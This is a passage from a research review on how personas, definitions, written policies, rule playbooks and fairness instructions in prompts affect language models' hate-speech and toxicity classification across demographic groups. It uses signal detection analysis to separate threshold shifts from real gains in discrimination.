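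- A value profile replaced the persona with a description of the group's values, which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote after reading seven posts that members of the group had labelled offensive and seven that they had not.

The persona prompt was significantly better than the default in 34 of the 64 comparisons and significantly worse in 7. The optimized prompt was better in 43 and worse in 5, and the value profile was better in 42 and worse in 8. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 64 comparisons, so the benefit is real on this dataset.

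However, the optimized prompts and value profiles both use labels from the demographic group, so they do not test what a model knows about that group. Their advantage over the plain persona may come from those labels.

None of the three worked well for Hispanic women. The persona improved the match in one of the eight models and worsened it in two, while the value profile worsened it in six and improved it in none. Results for Black women were also weak. The persona improved the match in two models and worsened it in one.

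Atil and colleagues then combined the four prompts by giving their yes-or-no answers for each post to a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that learned from part of the group's labels which combinations of answers meant "offensive". Unlike a majority vote, which weights every prompt equally, the SVM can learn that, for Hispanic women, a yes from the default prompt is more reliable than one from the value profile. The SVM beat the default prompt in 58 of the 64 comparisons and was never significantly worse. It needs labelled data from every group and four model calls for each post.

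The combination raised accuracy but did not make it equal across groups. For Qwen 2.5 32B, F1 under the default prompt ranged from 0.63 for Asian women to 0.77 for Hispanic women. With the SVM, it ranged from 0.69 for Asian women to 0.86 for Native American men, so the gap between the best and worst results grew from 0.14 to 0.17. The groups labelled different shares of posts as offensive, which affects F1, but these results don't support the claim that the method removes disparities between them.

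### Can a model's starting point explain the conflict?

Atil and colleagues found that their models called fewer posts offensive when the prompt included a persona. In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, personas mostly raised instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings for the groups where the match with human ratings got worse. Both results would make sense if a persona mainly changed how readily a model flags texts in general. A model that flags too much would improve if a persona made it flag less and get worse if a persona made it flag more.

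Atil and colleagues' default prompt may well have led to too many flags, since almost any insulting post could offend someone. Asking how one particular person would feel sets a higher flagging threshold. In that case, personas should help most for groups that called few posts offensive and least for groups that called many offensive. The table compares each group's labels with its F1 scores, averaged over the eight models:

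| Annotator group | Share of posts labelled offensive | F1, default prompt | F1, persona prompt | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 36.6% | 66.1% | 72.1% | +6.0 |
| Native American men | 40.5% | 74.8% | 76.3% | +1.5 |
| Hispanic men | 50.1% | 72.6% | 75.1% | +2.5 |
| Asian women | 51.1% | 62.6% | 65.3% | +2.6 |
| Black women | 54.1% | 66.4% | 67.0% | +0.6 |
| White women | 54.1% | 69.8% | 71.9% | +2.1 |
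| White men | 56.7% | 71.9% | 73.8% | +1.9 |
| Hispanic women | 65.4% | 74.9% | 74.4% | −0.5 |

The largest gain in F1 is for Asian men, who labelled the fewest posts offensive, and the only loss is for Hispanic women, who labelled the most. Across the eight groups, the correlation between the share of offensive labels and the change in F1 is −0.78. But without these two groups, the correlation among the other six is almost zero, so the table is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it.

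The tweets about sexism allow a more direct test, because Magnossão de Paula and colleagues compared each persona with every group of annotators, not just the one it named. If a persona conveys a group's perspective, it should improve agreement with that group more than with others. For GPT-4, the female persona raised agreement with women from 0.365 to 0.401 and agreement with men from 0.325 to 0.360, nearly the same gain. The male persona raised agreement with men only to 0.336, less than the female persona did.

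Age personas also mostly changed GPT-4's labels in ways that were not specific to the age group named. Agreement with annotators aged 18 to 22 was 0.421 without a persona, 0.455 with a persona of that age and 0.463 with a persona over 45. For annotators aged 23 to 45 and those over 45, GPT-4's agreement was highest with the matching persona, but for the over-45 group it was almost as high with the persona aged 18 to 22 (0.452 against 0.457). For GPT-4o, every age persona lowered agreement with every age group.

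*Demographic Prompting at Scale*, by Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), shows that the effect of demographic prompting depends on the dataset, even when the models and prompt wording stay the same. They tested five open models with every combination of the annotator traits in each dataset. On a collection of comments rated for toxicity, four of the five models improved with at least one combination. Mistral 7B did best with LGBTQ status and political affiliation, which raised its agreement with annotators from 0.276 to 0.323 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, only two models improved, both when given the annotator's race, and adding age lowered Gemma's agreement from 0.248 to 0.152.

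The toxicity dataset records eight traits, which gives 255 combinations, while POPQUORN's five traits give 31. With more combinations, the best one is more likely to look good by chance. But some single traits also produced significant gains on the toxicity data, so chance is not the whole explanation. Prompts with all eight traits were never the best, so a fuller description does not necessarily make a persona more accurate.

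Differences in measurement add to the disagreement:

| Study | Human ratings | Measure | Effect of personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occhipinti and colleagues | POPQUORN, five levels | Similarity of distributions, s | Worse match with Black annotators and with women |
| Sun and colleagues | POPQUORN, five levels | Distance from the group's average | "Black" prompt helped three of nine models and hurt three |
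| Atil and colleagues | Social Bias Frames, yes or no | Errors on each post | Better in 34 of 64 comparisons, worse in 7 |
| Magnossão de Paula and colleagues | Tweets about sexism, yes or no | Agreement beyond chance | Depends on the model, and often similar for groups the persona doesn't name |
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Toxicity data and POPQUORN, five levels | Agreement beyond chance, with part credit for near misses | Four of five models gained on toxicity, two on POPQUORN |

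Many rating changes that affect s leave a yes-or-no label unchanged. If a persona raises a comment's rating from 4 to 5, s changes, but a classifier that flags ratings of 3 or higher still flags the comment. A persona can therefore distort a group's ratings without adding any errors on a yes-or-no test. A small shift in ratings near the cut-off can also change many labels while barely affecting s.

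Occhipinti et al. and Atil et al. both used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Running these models with both sets of prompts on both datasets would show how much of the conflict comes from the prompts' wording and how much from the data. Researchers would also need to report how often each model flags posts without a persona, which Atil et al. don't do for their default prompt.

### How much a persona adds about a group

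Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tried to separate a general correction from knowledge of a group. They prompted nine models on three datasets, including POPQUORN, to estimate what share of people would find a text offensive, then predict whether a given annotator would be more or less likely than others to object, and finally predict that annotator's label.

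Adding the annotator's demographics hardly changed the accuracy of individual predictions, which stayed at about 59%. It did improve estimates of what the whole population thought, even though one annotator's age or race gives no information about the average of all annotators. Wang and colleagues suggest that mentioning a particular person makes a model less likely to predict that everyone agrees. Without demographics, the models predicted for 37% of the texts that fewer than 10% of people would object. With demographics, this share fell to about 27%, while the true figure was 17%.

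Some of the improvement may come from averaging. A model that sees a different profile for each annotator gives several estimates for the same text, and their average is usually more accurate than a single estimate. When Wang and colleagues averaged the estimates for each text, including demographics lowered the mean squared error from 0.065 to 0.051, a significant improvement. For single estimates, the error fell only from 0.067 to 0.061, which could be due to chance.

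When the prompt only stated the annotator's traits, the models nearly always predicted no difference between that annotator and everyone else. Telling them to reason about how the text might affect someone with those traits worked better. For example, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese annotator would object to a post on a historically sensitive subject, although annotators from Japan generally flag fewer texts. Such successes were rare. When a group's reaction to a text differed from its usual tendency, the models predicted the direction less than four percentage points better than chance.

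Variation within demographic groups also limits how well any persona can predict individual ratings. In these datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text, and in POPQUORN the maximum was 2.6%. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. A persona could match a group's average tendency perfectly and still predict most members' individual ratings little better than a prompt without a persona.

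## Definitions, policies and fairness instructions in the prompt

Instead of naming a person whose judgment the model should imitate, an operator can tell it which rule to apply. There are several ways to do this, and each could correct a different kind of error. The examples in this table are invented:

| Addition to the prompt | Example | Error it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Hate speech attacks people for their race, religion, sex or disability." | The model flags "You are an idiot" because its concept of hate speech is broader than the operator's. |
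| Policy | "Remove claims that a group is less than human. Keep posts that quote such claims to condemn them." | The model applies the general rule but gets a recurring exception wrong. |
| Fairness instruction | "Apply the same standard to every group." | The model flags a sentence about Muslims but passes the same sentence about women. |

Definitions and policies overlap, since a definition with enough components becomes a short policy. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) builds definitions from components such as a basic statement, a list of problematic content and an exception for speech that is offensive but not hateful.

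### A definition that lists sex

Wang and Song repeated their identity-swap test with one line added to the prompt, HateCheck's definition of hate speech. The definition covers sex, gender identity and sexual orientation as protected characteristics, along with race, religion, disability, age, pregnancy, family status and national or ethnic origin. The models, the 2,947 sentences and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

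| Model and target group | Excess misses without the definition | Excess misses with it | Change, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.5) |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.5) |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 | +3.8 (1.8 to 6.1) |

GLM's excess for women hardly moved, from 1.6 to 1.5 points.

Neither reduction for women is statistically significant, but Wang and Song's conclusion that the definition left the gap unchanged is too strong for their data. The interval for DeepSeek runs from a slight increase in the gap to its almost complete removal. A gap did remain with the definition, since the excess was clearly above zero for both Hy4 (4.1 to 9.6 points) and DeepSeek (1.0 to 4.5).

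The models also gave much the same reasons as before. In 20 of Hy4's 27 remaining misses and 8 of DeepSeek's 9, they still described the hostility as personal. DeepSeek wrote that a threat to murder "that woman" did not target her for belonging to a protected group, yet it flagged the same threat against each of the other six groups. The models may have taken this reason from the definition, which requires abuse to be aimed at people for being part of a group, but that condition applies equally to all seven versions of the sentence.

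The definition made Hy4 worse on sentences about immigrants. The model missed 13 that it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants "are not listed among the protected groups". HateCheck's gold labels treat immigrants as protected, but its definition mentions only national or ethnic origin. Hy4 followed the wording it received, so an operator could probably fix this error by adding immigration status to the list.

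Wang and Song infer that models leave out what a definition omits but tend not to apply what it includes. Only Hy4 left out what the definition omitted, and Wang and Song tested only one definition. An untested version stating that "women like you" counts as an attack on women might work better.

A rationale that cites a definition from the prompt is weak evidence that the model applied it. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory slur use to their prompt, words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became prominent in the models' rationales. The verdicts improved less consistently, and some models became less accurate with the same prompt.

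### Models trained to apply a written policy

Any instruction-tuned model can receive a policy in its prompt, but some models have extra training for this purpose. In October 2025, OpenAI released two of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, as open-weight models. The operator supplies a policy and the text to judge. The model first reasons in writing about how the policy applies (its chain of thought), then gives a label.

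OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model classifies content using the operator's own categories, definitions and thresholds. The operator can change these rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, has much of its standard trained into its weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the gpt-oss-safeguard models for nuanced subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier for each risk, and for uses where a good explanation matters more than speed.

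*Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a related design that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system retrieves relevant parts of a policy and bases its judgment on them. The system's hate speech policy, written by safety experts, defines protected identities and types of hate and includes examples of borderline cases.

The extra training made OpenAI's models better at following policies. In one internal test, the models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). These scores sound low because a single wrong label counts as a failure for the whole text. If errors were independent,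 a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right for only about 47% of texts. On ToxicChat, a public test based on users' messages to a chatbot, the gain was smaller, from an F1 of 76.7% to 79.3%.

OpenAI reports no moderation errors by target group, author group or annotator group. Its only fairness results come from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer, so the correct response is that it is unknown. The larger model answered 93% of these questions correctly, compared with 87% for the original model. A model can do well on them and still miss more hate speech against one group than another, so the documentation doesn't show whether these models have smaller disparities.

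OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than its new models. The new models are also slow and expensive, so the company uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version examines. OpenAI adds that the chain of thought can contain invented material, including statements that do not reflect the policy, so it may not explain the label.

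### Adding exceptions to a policy

A policy's wording affects the flagging threshold for every group. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) uses one prompt that tells the model to remove only content that explicitly dehumanises people, and another that tells it to remove anything potentially offensive and adds "When in doubt, remove." An operator who switched from the first to the second would expect fewer misses and more false positives for posts about any group.

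More specific rules could correct errors without such a general shift. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) tests a system called LEDGER, which adds a "playbook" of about ten rules to a policy. A strong model writes the rules after examining another model's errors on labelled examples. Exceptions come before rules for finding violations, and each rule states when it does not apply. The classifier must cite the rule it used, so LEDGER can count the errors each rule fixes and the errors it causes. LEDGER keeps the reliable rules, rewrites others and deletes those never used.

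On 500 posts from HateXplain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 60.2% of the time with the policy alone and 68.6% with the playbook. The rules corrected 79 errors and introduced 37. The table shows how often the model labelled a post about a group as hate speech when the gold label was "offensive" or "normal". Gemini 4 Argon wrote one playbook and Claude Opus 5.5 the other:

| Target group (number of posts) | Policy alone | With Gemini's playbook | With Claude's playbook |
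|---|---|---|---|
| African (23) | 60.9% | 34.8% | 60.9% |
| Islam (19) | 57.9% | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| Gay people (29) | 31.0% | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Jewish (11) | 81.8% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Women (29) | 13.8% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Refugees (17) | 23.5% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Arab (4) | 25.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| White people (9) | 44.4% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| All groups | 40.9% | 16.8% | 26.3% |

With Gemini's playbook, the rate fell for every group, one of the most favourable results for any prompt. (The figures by group add up to 21 wrongly labelled posts, but the overall rate implies 23, so there must be a small error somewhere.) The same playbook also lowered the overall rate for two models that were not used to write it, from 48.9% to 33.6% for Gemma 4 and from 54.7% to 26.3% for GLM-5.2.

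But the gap between groups remained wide. The difference between posts about Jews and posts about women was 68 points with the policy alone and 64 with Gemini's playbook. That comparison is very uncertain because there are only 11 posts about Jews, but the rate for the African group was also still 34.8% when the rate for women was zero. Claude's playbook didn't lower the rate for the African group, so which groups benefit depends on which model writes the rules. These figures cover only posts that the classifier labelled too severely, so they don't show whether the exceptions also caused it to miss more hate against some groups.

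### Asking for fairness directly

In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, Atwood and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2 whether comments from the Civil Comments dataset were toxic. They counted a comment as harmless only if none of its raters had found it toxic. PaLM 2 flagged harmless comments about Muslims 1.89 times as often as those about Christians, and those about Jews 1.48 times as often. For most other groups, the ratio relative to the majority group in the same category was closer to 1, for example 1.11 for women, 1.06 for Black people and 0.90 for gay people.

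They then tried three prompts. In one they asked the model to be as fair as possible, in another they added that this applied to comments about religion, and in another they named the specific group, such as Jewish people. The prompts either raised the classifier's AUC over all comments but left the ratio high, or lowered the ratio but lowered the AUC too.

Atwood and colleagues conclude that the prompts had little or no effect on fairness. Yet they report that, with the prompts, false-positive rates were still about 40% higher for Muslims and Jews than for Christians. For Muslims, the original excess was 89%, so the prompts would have cut it by more than half, a substantial improvement even if they made other results worse. The researchers tested only a few prompts on one model that is now old, and did not compare miss rates.

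They also give a reason to expect little from asking a model to be fair. Group fairness is a property of many decisions taken together, but the model judges one comment at a time. When it judges a comment about Muslims, it has no record of how it treated comments about Christians, so the instruction "be fair" gives it nothing to compare.

More recent evidence is more favourable on some measures. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested three small models on Civil Comments and Jigsaw, another collection of online comments. They instructed the models not to rely on stereotypes or biases about race, gender or religion, depending on the test. In all 18 combinations of model, dataset and characteristic, accuracy rose and the models' probabilities changed less when the researchers swapped the group mentioned in a comment.

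Results for error rates were mixed. The measure of disparity adds up how far each group's rate is from the average, so rates of 10%, 20% and 30% give 20 points. The disparity in false positives fell in 15 of the 18 comparisons, but the disparity in misses rose in 11. The table shows the results for religion, which compare Christians, Muslims and Jews, before and after the instruction:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Disparity in false positives, in points | Disparity in misses, in points |
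|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Civil Comments | 71.3% → 78.1% | 36.8 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 4.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Civil Comments | 77.5% → 80.5% | 21.1 → 4.7 | 5.2 → 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Civil Comments | 66.3% → 73.9% | 42.1 → 28.6 | 3.0 → 7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Jigsaw | 65.2% → 87.2% | 31.9 → 4.0 | 8.3 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Jigsaw | 77.3% → 89.3% | 17.4 → 3.1 | 5.9 → 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Jigsaw | 56.5% → 67.5% | 18.6 → 14.2 | 6.3 → 2.1 |

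In the two Jigsaw tests with the smaller models, the instruction removed most of the gap between groups in false-positive rates but created a gap in the share of toxic comments missed. The most likely explanation is that these models flagged far too much at first and the instruction raised their flagging threshold. Suppose a model flags 50% of harmless comments about Muslims and 30% of those about Christians, and misses hardly any toxic ones. If a higher threshold reduces the false-positive rates to 5% and 3%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2. But the model now misses more toxic comments, perhaps 40% of those about one group and 15% of those about the other, which creates a new gap of 25 points. The exact size of the new disparities in the tests is uncertain because the Jigsaw test has only about 200 comments per religion, and probably few of them are toxic.

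Another prompt in the same study, which gave labelled examples about each group but did not mention fairness, supports this explanation for Llama. On Jigsaw's religion test, accuracy rose to 86.8%, the disparity in false positives fell to 4.8 points and the disparity in misses rose to 23.2 points. The fairness instruction may therefore have worked on Llama largely by correcting how much it flags overall. For the two Qwen models, however, the examples made the probabilities more sensitive to swapping the group, whereas the fairness instruction made them less sensitive. This difference is the best evidence that the instruction can affect how a model treats groups, not only how much it flags.

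Fairness instructions have uneven effects outside moderation too. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested economic guidance for people in India and found that asking for a "fair and unbiased" response reduced demographic differences for many models but increased them for others.

### Showing the model several versions at once

A prompt can include several versions of a comment so that the model compares them instead of judging each in isolation. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced the group in a sentence with several others and measured how much a model's scores varied. If the variation was large, they showed the model all the versions together in a second prompt, which instructed it to judge the message without regard to the group and to keep the scores within 0.02 of one another.

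The variation almost disappeared. On one dataset of indirect hate speech, the average variance of GPT-3.5's scores fell from more than 0.11 to about 0.0001 or less, so the typical spread shrank from about 0.34 to 0.01. But the prompt required this result. It even included an instruction to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to successive scores so that they would not be identical. These offsets alone have a variance of 0.000067, which is almost exactly the variance that remained in many of the tests.

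Scores can also be equal but wrong. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the scores for Black people, white people and immigrants go from 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 to 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. With a cut-off of 0.75, the classifier would flag two of the three at the original scores and none at the new ones. All the texts in the evaluation were hateful, and the researchers did not measure accuracy, so the results can't show how often this happened. The approach would be more convincing if the equalised scores also separated hateful from harmless texts.

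### Wording and order

Changes that have nothing to do with fairness can move error rates just as much. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that models' answers depend on the phrasing of the prompt, the definition of the labels, and the choice and order of examples. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured some of these effects in moderation. In one variant, the researchers exchanged the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In another, they reworded the policy but kept its meaning. Each cell shows false positives followed by misses:

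| Model and test | Original prompt | Letters exchanged | Policy reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 16% / 3% | 24% / 0% |

A model may choose one letter more often than another regardless of its meaning, which would explain why swapping the letters affects the results. Gemma went from flagging too much to missing nearly half of what it should have flagged. These are small, older models, and the tests do not compare demographic groups. The results still show why an experiment on a fairness instruction needs a control prompt that changes the wording without mentioning fairness. Without one, researchers may credit the fairness instruction with an effect that any rewording could have had.

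A policy's format can also change decisions about individual posts even when overall metrics look the same, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns.

### Why a tuned prompt may not transfer

A prompt that corrects a model's errors on one test set may add errors on another where the model starts with the opposite fault. On HateXplain, the model labelled too many posts as hate speech, so LEDGER mostly learned exceptions. On Social Bias Frames, the model mainly missed implied hate, so LEDGER wrote more rules for finding violations. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.0%, but the false-positive rate for posts about the tracked groups rose from 7.4% to 18.5%. The size of this effect is uncertain because the rate rests on only 27 posts, with false positives rising from two to five. Badhe and Tiwari had set LEDGER to tolerate a rise of up to ten points when it chose between playbooks.

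Gold labels also differ between datasets, so a rule that matches one dataset's definition of "offensive" can contradict another's. Exceptions that help on a dataset with many reclaimed slurs would rarely apply elsewhere. Badhe and Tiwari learned a separate playbook for each dataset, so they showed successful transfer to new models but not to new kinds of posts.

Choosing the best-scoring of many prompts also exaggerates how much that prompt helps. Suppose an operator tries 20 equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 500 texts. If their errors were independent, the best one would score nearly four points above average by chance. In practice the prompts would share many errors, which makes the exaggeration smaller for overall accuracy. The exaggeration is larger for a single target group with only 20 or 30 posts, and an operator trying to reduce a disparity has to look at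 results for individual groups.

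## Telling a smaller disparity from a hidden one

A prompt can shrink the gap between groups by making the classifier flag fewer texts, as some fairness instructions seem to have done. The classifier may still be just as bad at telling harmless texts from toxic ones for the group that fared worst.

A prompt mitigates a disparity if it makes the classifier separate toxic from harmless texts more equally across groups. It masks the disparity if the reported gap shrinks but the unequal separation remains, or if the prompt shifts the harm to another type of error or another group. For example, the definition Wang and Song added to the prompt narrowed Hy4's gap for women a little, perhaps by chance, but more than doubled the model's excess misses for immigrants.

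More equal separation helps someone only if results improve for the group that fared worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses "levelling down" to describe systems that reach equality by performing worse for the better-served group without benefiting anyone else. The "not lonely" persona had a similar effect on Qwen3, whose gap between posts about gender and posts about religion shrank mainly because it made more errors on the posts about religion.

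### What a higher threshold does to the gap

Suppose a classifier gives every text a score and flags those above a threshold. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the text is toxic, so 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%. Scores for harmless texts about group A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Scores for harmless texts about group B are higher on average and follow N(0.5,1), perhaps because the group's name often appeared in abusive training texts. Scores for toxic texts about either group follow N(2,1).

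The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that score above the threshold t, or 1 − Φ(t − mean), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. At a threshold of 1, the rate is 1 − Φ(1) = 15.9% for group A and 1 − Φ(0.5) = 30.9% for group B. The classifier misses Φ(1 − 2) = 15.9% of toxic texts about each group.

The operator now tries two prompts. One lowers every score by 1, which has the same effect as raising the threshold from 1 to 2. The other lowers only the average score of harmless texts about group B, from 0.5 to 0.2.

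| | Original prompt | Higher threshold | Better separation for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, group A | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| False positives, group B | 30.9% | 6.7% | 21.2% |
| Gap, in points | 15.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Ratio of B to A | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Misses, both groups | 15.9% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| AUC, group A | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUC, group B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The higher threshold narrows the gap slightly more than the prompt that improves separation, but it makes the classifier miss half of all toxic texts, while the prompt adds no misses. With the higher threshold, harmless texts about group B are also almost three times as likely to be flagged as those about group A, up from about twice as likely. The AUC within each group stays the same because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change their order.

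Other common measures can make a higher threshold look like a better classifier. If 10% of the texts are toxic, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases F1 for group B from 36% to 48%. A researcher could therefore report a smaller false-positive gap and a higher F1 when the prompt has only made the classifier flag fewer texts. Flagging far more texts would also close the gap, because at a threshold of −3 the classifier flags almost every text about both groups.

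The AUC within each group also misses some disparities. If toxic texts about group B also scored 0.5 higher, both groups would have an AUC of 0.92, but the false-positive gap at a threshold of 1 would still be 15 points. A prompt that removed this shift would reduce the disparity without changing either AUC. Researchers therefore also need the BPSN and BNSP AUCs, which compare texts about a group with texts about other subjects.

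Real models also separate hateful from harmless texts better for some groups than for others. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models without personas, and the average AUC was 0.69 for texts about LGBTQ people but only 0.57 for texts about women. Every model had its lowest AUC on texts about either women or Black people. If scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, separate cut-offs that each missed half the hateful texts about a group would flag roughly 40% of the harmless texts about women and 24% of those about LGBTQ people. The classifier would therefore still be worse at judging texts about women, even with a separate cut-off for each group.

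### Do prompts change separation or only the threshold?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to answer this when only the error rates are available. It uses two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, F is the false-positive rate, and z is the inverse of Φ. A higher d′ means better separation, and a higher c means fewer flags. In the worked example, raising the threshold increases c by 1 for both groups but leaves d′ at 2.0 for group A and 1.5 for group B.

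Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models. They studied whether models refuse unsafe requests, not whether they label texts as toxic, and did not compare demographic groups. They gave ten of the models 850 safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). These included instructions to prioritise refusing unsafe requests, to answer directly, or to ask clarifying questions.

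The type of prompt affected how readily models refused much more than how well they separated unsafe from safe requests. On a measure of how much variation a factor explains once the others are set aside, prompt type scored 0.29 for the refusal threshold and 0.08 for separation. The choice of model scored 0.91 for separation, so an operator who wants better separation may gain more by changing the model than the prompt.

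More precise instructions also mainly changed the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared vague prompts, prompts that gave concrete conditions for acting, and prompts that also specified what to do when in doubt. From the vaguest to the most detailed prompts, the average threshold c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while average d′ hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41). With the most detailed prompts, a model with these values would refuse about 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%.

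The evidence is weaker for the three strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because each received only 28 to 30 different requests. The study also used a small model to decide which responses were refusals. Its final labels sorted responses into six kinds and matched a human rater's labels for 69% of a sample of 105 responses.

In persona experiments by Gajewska and colleagues, short in-group personas more than halved Gemini 2.0 Flash's false-positive gap. Applying the same formulas to the average error rates for the six target groups gives a d′ of 1.51 without a persona and 1.48 with one, while c rises from 0.75 to 0.98. On average, the personas changed the threshold but not the separation. Separation was worst for texts about Jews, both without the persona (d′ of about 0.95) and with it (about 1.1). That small rise could be due to chance, since there were about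 100 texts of each kind. The smaller false-positive gap therefore mostly masked the disparity.

Their later system, in which a moderator consults simulated community members, gives a different result. Compared with the plain prompt, d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.5 and the gap in misses narrowed sharply. This looks like mitigation, although the simulated members may not be the cause.

These calculations assume that the scores of toxic and harmless texts are equally spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested that assumption on three models answering factual questions, and it failed for all of them. In the instruction-tuned models, one distribution was roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide as the other. If toxic texts in the worked example had a standard deviation of 1.67 instead of 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 would increase d′ for group A from 1.6 to 2.0, even though the scores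 had not changed. A small rise in d′ is therefore weak evidence of better separation unless researchers also test several thresholds.

### Averages, rationales and untested wordings

A study that reports both kinds of error can still mislead if it averages over groups. The personas that Occhipinti and colleagues tested had almost no effect on average, but they reduced agreement with Black annotators' offensiveness ratings.

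The modest persona effects that Debevc and colleagues report are also weak evidence about whether personas change disparities. They measure prompt effects by the average probability of hate over a test set that is half hateful and half harmless, with all ten target groups combined. If a persona raised the probability by 0.1 for hateful texts and lowered it by 0.1 for harmless ones, the classifier would distinguish the two better, but the average would stay the same.

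Averages can also hide the new errors that a useful rule introduces. In the playbook that Badhe and Tiwari tested, one rule removed 14 false positives about the tracked groups from the training posts, more than any other rule. The model cited this rule for 63 posts and labelled only 30 of them correctly. Compared with its labels under the policy alone, the model corrected 16 errors on these posts, introduced 8 and left 25 uncorrected. The rule was worth having, but reporting only its net gain of 8 correct labels would hide the 33 posts that the model labelled wrongly.

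A model's labels can also improve while its stated reasons do not, as happened when Yang and colleagues gave Mistral personas. In such cases, the prompt may have corrected only a general tendency to flag too much text as toxic, though poor reasons alone don't prove this.

Changing the reason and checking whether the label changes is more informative. Badhe and Tiwari report that editing or deleting a rule changed the labels mainly for posts where the model had cited that rule. This suggests that the cited rules influenced the labels, though the model may sometimes have cited a rule it did not use.

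Finally, a prompt may work only under the conditions in which researchers tested it. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), none of several debiasing prompts consistently stopped models' existing biases from carrying over into their answers. In one set of results, the correlation that measures this carry-over was 0.08 for nationality but 0.97 for age and 0.99 for socio-economic status, so an auditor who tested only nationality would have considered the prompt a success.

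Small technical changes can also affect how much disparity remains. Ren and colleagues almost eliminated the variation in scores between groups by instructing models to keep the scores nearly equal. With Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, the remaining variance was about 90 times larger at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0. More generally, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) warns that mitigation methods can work much better in existing tests than in realistic settings. It recommends changing the model's internal representations instead of relying only on prompts.

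### What a model represents and what its answers use

Error rates can't show whether a persona works by drawing on what a model has learned about a group. Robbani (2026) investigated this in *Readable, Faithful, Used* by examining the internal states of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The study concerns answers to opinion surveys, not toxicity labels.

Robbani used 169 groups that each combine two traits, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and real answers from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey. For each pair of groups with the same kinds of traits, he measured how far apart their survey answers were and how far apart the model's internal states were when it processed descriptions of the two groups. If the internal states match the survey, groups with similar opinions should have similar internal states.

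At some locations in the model, the two sets of distances correlated at up to 0.63, even after a correction for choosing the best of more than a thousand locations. The correlation was much weaker for combinations of race and religion, at 0.21 to 0.32.

The model hardly used this information. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the predicted answers moved on average only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, which is less than 2% of the total prediction error of about 0.37. For an instruction-tuned version of the model, the figure was 3.9%. In one example, the real answers of two age groups differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's predictions differed by only 1.7. The average counts only net movement towards the new group's answers, so larger changes in opposite directions could partly cancel out.

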